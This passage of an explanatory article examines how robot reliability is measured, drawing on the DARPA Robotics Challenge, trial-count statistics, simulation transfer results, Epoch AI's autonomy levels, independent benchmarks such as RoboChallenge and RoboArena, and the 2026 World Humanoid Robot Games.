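The differences were often small, such as KAIST's slightly longer drill bit. WPI-CMU had to adjust several settings that had been stable throughout practice, perhaps because its robot was running on a battery for the first time. CHIMP had trouble with changes in friction. At the rehearsal, WPI-CMU's robot caught its protective head cage on a door frame while stepping sideways through the doorway. Its software detected the unexpected force and kept both feet on the ground.

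Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more testing in simulation would have made much difference. Engineers can vary the things they think of, such as the position of a valve, but few would think to vary the length of a drill bit. The main reason to have outsiders set the test is that they may vary things the engineers would not.

### How many trials are enough

A course of eight tasks is demanding even for a good robot. If it succeeds at each task 95% of the time, and failures are independent and final, it completes all eight in

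0.95^8 ≈ 66%

of its runs. To complete 99% of runs, it would need a success rate of almost 99.9% per task.

Proving such a rate takes a great many trials. A robot that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time gets through n trials without a failure with probability 0.999^n. For 95% confidence that the true rate is higher than that, the probability has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the robot fails once. At five minutes each, including resets, 3,000 trials take 250 hours. If the engineers then change the software, the old trials are weak evidence about the new version.

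Most research uses far fewer trials. If a robot succeeds in all ten trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is above 74%. NVIDIA asks whether a policy that succeeds nine times out of ten has a true success rate of 90%. At the same confidence level, the rate could be as low as 61%.

For *LocoManiLab*, Wang and colleagues tested policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, running ten trials per policy on each of three tasks: opening a fridge, carrying a cup from a shelf to a desk, and handling boxes on a conveyor. The best policy, Xiaomi's XR-1, succeeded in 21 of its 30 trials (70%), compared with 16 for the runner-up, a difference that could easily be luck. XR-1 opened the fridge in eight of ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

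The three policies also ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, which the researchers take as support for testing in simulation. But three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The researchers call for more physical trials.

A commercial robot collects evidence much faster. A warehouse machine making 8,000 grasps a day makes 3,000 in nine hours. Reliability is therefore easiest to establish in jobs that robots already do, though people most want to know it for the jobs where it is hardest to measure.

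### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A large number of trials is little help if they all use the tasks from training. In simulation, Wang and colleagues tested twelve policies on 234 tasks in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and other rooms. Each policy had trained on 100 of those tasks. These are the results for three of the strongest policies and the weakest:

| Policy | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar rooms | New tasks, new rooms |
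|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 80.2% | 25.2% | 8.2% |
| DM0.5 | 77.9% | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| π0.5 | 67.7% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Diffusion Policy | 14.7% | 1.5% | 0% |

Xiaomi could accurately report an 80% success rate for XR-1 on familiar tasks, but the rate was only 25% on new tasks in the same room. On familiar multi-step tasks, XR-1's success rate was 71% when only textures and lighting changed, and 40% when the researchers also moved the camera, distorted its lens and added stray objects.

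### Epoch AI's five levels

The broadest recent attempt to establish what robots can do is by Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*. Their review, published by Epoch AI in February, covers 14 tasks and considers the best robot for each, whatever its shape. It leaves out robots that follow a script or have a remote operator. The reviewers gave each task one of five levels:

1. **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
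2. **Significant limits in lab:** robots have the individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. **Validated in lab:** robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled places.
4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the job in the real world, within a limited area or role.
5. **Production deployment:** robots do the job commercially and meet its safety and quality standards.

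Only two of the 14 tasks reached the top level: picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater. Six of the ratings are:

| Task | Level | Reliability | Speed | Transfer to new places or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Production | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Thousands of kinds of object, in a stable setting |
| Food delivery | Pilot | High, but wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones in a few cities |
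| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | Towels 5 times slower than a person, jeans at least 10 | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow, with videos sped up as much as tenfold | New homes and objects |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | Dishwasher work about 40% slower | Some wiping and storing in new homes |
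| Assembling furniture | Early research | One robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | Not stated | None |

Rivière and Denain conclude that robots work where the surroundings are controlled or the task is forgiving. Navigation is forgiving, and warehouse owners can arrange the building to suit the robot. Amazon's picking arm Vulcan, for example, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item.

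The reviewers see transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks outside the training data, as the main obstacle. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting, and the reviewers advise against assuming transfer unless someone has shown it.

They are less worried about speed, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But a robot working at a quarter of a person's speed does only five hours' worth of human work in that time, which is less than one shift. Speed matters less at home, because the owner can go out while the robot folds the washing.

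The ratings are sensible, but the figures behind them vary in quality. The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists. Many others come from the companies that make the robots, and some are hard to reconcile. For example, DYNA Robotics had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, reportedly at 60% of human speed. The robot therefore averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, which at 60% of human speed would mean that a person takes about a minute to fold one.

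DYNA's commercial record is more convincing. Its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. The 1% failure rate, about 2,000 towels, is tolerable in a laundry but would not be in a hospital pharmacy. The Chinese battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. That is impressive for a contact task, though the robots handle the same kind of connector all day.

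### Changes since February

Later reports mostly support the ratings. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* reports that Agility's humanoid Digit had moved over 100,000 containers at one customer's warehouse by April. This is good evidence of steady paid work, but we can't calculate a reliability rate without knowing how often Digit failed or needed rescue.

Robots have improved slightly at laundry. In April, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, which is a stronger form of transfer than Epoch had found. But Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in The Conversation in October (*Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, 2026) that no robot could reliably sort, wash, dry, fold and iron clothes.

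For tidying and kitchen work, the new evidence is mostly discouraging. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford's annual AI Index. The *AI Index Report 2026* describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. An average like 88% depends heavily on the choice of tasks, so Epoch's separate ratings are more useful. Still, the drop Wang and colleagues measured on new household tasks is consistent with the high failure rate.

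Furniture assembly has no comparable new result. The closest is from the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, where robots struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026).

Legged robots have become better at navigating, though often with human help. Scientific American reports that the robots in April's half-marathon in Beijing ran on a course they had rehearsed, and that the winner, Lightning, crashed into a barricade and needed its handlers to set it upright. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin told AIhub (2026) that teams at RoboCup, an international robot football contest, can now run humanoids without people following them around.

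### The Robot Olympics

Benjie Holson's list of 15 household challenges was a fairer test than most demonstrations because Physical Intelligence, the company that attempted them, had not chosen the tasks. It fine-tuned its latest model on each task, usually with less than nine hours of recordings. Turning a sock inside out required about eight hours of recordings. The robots also opened and went through a self-closing door with a lever handle, the hardest task in Holson's "full body" category.

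The robots had a success rate of 52% and completed 72% of the steps on average. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without first training it on other robot data. That model completed 9% of the steps and never succeeded. So nine hours were enough only because the main model had already learned a great deal from other robot tasks.

The results do not show how well the robots would perform in another house. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that lock. Holson told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He estimated that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data.

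Even so, the results shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He still expects a long delay between a working demonstration and a product. Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, were on the road in 2009, but he did not ride in one as a paying passenger until 2024.

### Independent tests on real robots

RoboChallenge tests policies from different developers on the same real robots. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks for arms in fixed positions. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* (2026) gives the number of attempts as ten per task, so each policy's overall result rests on 300 trials. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* lists these results from February 2026:

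| Policy | Success rate | Score with credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| DM0 | 37.3% | 49.1 |
| π0.5 | 17.7% | 31.3 |
| π0 | 9.0% | 20.2 |

Each policy was tested in 300 trials, so the gaps between them are too large to be luck. The newer π0.5 succeeded about twice as often as π0, and DM0 succeeded about twice as often as π0.5. That is rapid progress, but DM0 still failed almost two-thirds of its attempts at tabletop tasks.

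These rates are far below the ones that companies report for their own robots. Part of the reason may be that RoboChallenge's staff set up the π models (*RoboChallenge*, 2025), and Physical Intelligence might have achieved higher rates with them. The tasks also differ from the company's own. RoboChallenge publishes a recording of every test, so outsiders can check the scoring. PRM-as-a-Judge has used the videos to rescore the policies with its own software.

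RoboArena takes a different approach, in which volunteers compare two policies at a time. As *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains, the comparisons produce Elo ratings, like those of chess players. In the standard formula, the expected score of policy A against policy B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the comparisons. This needs fewer trials than measuring every policy on every task, and volunteers can keep setting new tasks, so developers can't easily train for the test.

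But a rating is only relative, so a policy that succeeds 20% of the time can lead the table if its rivals succeed 10% of the time. Teams can also manipulate ratings. Some teams that volunteered as judges often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* A team could benefit by abandoning comparisons that its own policy was losing.

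NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, as on RoboArena. This is stronger evidence for testing in simulation than results from three policies on one humanoid. The ranking helps developers choose between policies, but it doesn't show how often a robot will fail, which a buyer needs to know.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing were the largest public test of 2026. Zhang, Tao and Sun (2026) report in *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* that 666 teams brought 2,056 robots, about four times as many as the year before. The 400-metre record for larger robots fell from 1 minute 28 seconds to 38 seconds. The Beijing government reports that the winning time in the 1,500 metres fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22 seconds (*2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*, 2026).

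The Games also had nine practical settings. In the office event, many robots arranged nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper autonomously. In the hotel event, robots had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock rooms, collect used linen and make beds, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Make Beds, Move Luggage in China’s Latest Work Test* (2026).

The firefighting event came closest to a repeat of the DRC. Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, describes the course at a real Beijing fire station. Each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves of different types, then find an extinguisher and put out a fire. The organisers chose the valves and the positions of the substances at random. Twelve teams competed on the first day, and three finished.

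Rain and changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise things. One finisher, from the company UniX AI, needed two attempts to aim its hand at the extinguisher. Its engineers had programmed it to try up to three times and stop when it saw white smoke. The Tiangong team completed only one of the three tasks.

Beijing Daily's *机器人关阀门扑明火* (2026) explains where the others had trouble. Most robots could find the boxes with hazard labels, but the valves were much harder and the extinguisher harder still. One robot crouched beside the extinguisher, tried several times to grasp the handle and knocked the extinguisher over. It weighed far more than most humanoids' grippers can hold. AgiBot, which finished, had fitted its robot with a wrist hook to take the weight.

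Teams could use remote operators, but for at most half the points on each task. The published accounts don't separate runs with operators from runs without them, so the three finishes don't show what robots could do by themselves. Some of the robots had wheels instead of feet. The event was harder than the DARPA Finals in some ways, because of its random valves and rain, but easier in others, because the robots didn't have to drive, climb stairs or cut through a wall.

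### Is the gap closing task by task?

An optimist can point to a growing list of tasks that robots have completed. Physical Intelligence quickly completed most of Holson's challenges, including some that he had expected to take a year or more. Robots fold towels for paying customers. If each new chore needs nine hours of recordings, a thousand chores need 9,000 hours, which is less than Physical Intelligence used to train its first model. Even if reliable work in varied homes takes a hundred times as many recordings, or two of Holson's tenfold steps, the total is 900,000 hours, and NVIDIA's collection of human movements is already larger.

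On a sceptical reading, each of these successes depends on a familiar setting, and demonstrations have improved faster than general ability. The fall from 80% to 25% on new tasks is the clearest evidence, and the results from Table30 and the fire station are consistent with it. Biswas, who is enthusiastic about the progress at RoboCup, said that functioning humanoids are "absolutely not" here yet. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at the Queensland University of Technology, wrote after the Games that humanoids were still a very long way from helping people at home.

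For now, the sceptics have better evidence about robots' general ability. The optimist's calculation treats every chore as separate and assumes that recordings are interchangeable, although NVIDIA's recordings show people rather than robots. It also omits the improvement needed to get from 52% to a rate that an owner would accept. But this could soon change, because general-purpose language models can already control a robot arm quite reliably and don't need a new set of demonstrations for every task. If they become faster and learn to handle contact, adding a task could take much less work.

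For each new task, most developers publish only the success rate in the original setting. The disagreement would be easier to settle if they also routinely published the hours of preparation and the success rate in a different setting.

### A Robotics Challenge without operators

A repeat of the DRC without operators could test whether a robot can do a long series of different jobs in an unfamiliar place, which no single one of these contests or benchmarks measures. In 2015 a person recognised the valve and chose what to do next. In the repeat, the robot would have to do both, then walk to the valve and turn it.

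Each existing test leaves out part of this. Table30 uses fixed arms, which don't have to walk or balance. *LocoManiLab* tests new rooms only in simulation. Warehouse robots work for months, but in buildings their owners have arranged for them. The firefighting event had the right kind of course, but it allowed operators and included only three tasks.

A new contest would also have to count how often people have to rescue a robot. Atkeson and colleagues were surprised by how many robots at the Finals needed people to lift or free them, and wrote that a disaster robot is useless if humans have to rescue it. Of the robots that attempted every task, they thought only CHIMP and WPI-CMU's robot might have gotten through both days without such help. Fung suggests measuring how long a robot can work before someone has to step in. In a contest without operators, a run could end at that point.

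Each team would also need far more than the two runs DARPA allowed. A robot that succeeds at each of eight tasks 95% of the time would complete both runs 44% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time would do so 85% of the time. Two perfect runs would therefore not reliably distinguish the stronger robot from the weaker one. Over 20 runs, the weaker robot would complete about 13 and the stronger one about 18. Between runs, the organisers would need to move the objects and change the doors, valves and tools, including details as small as the length of the drill bit.
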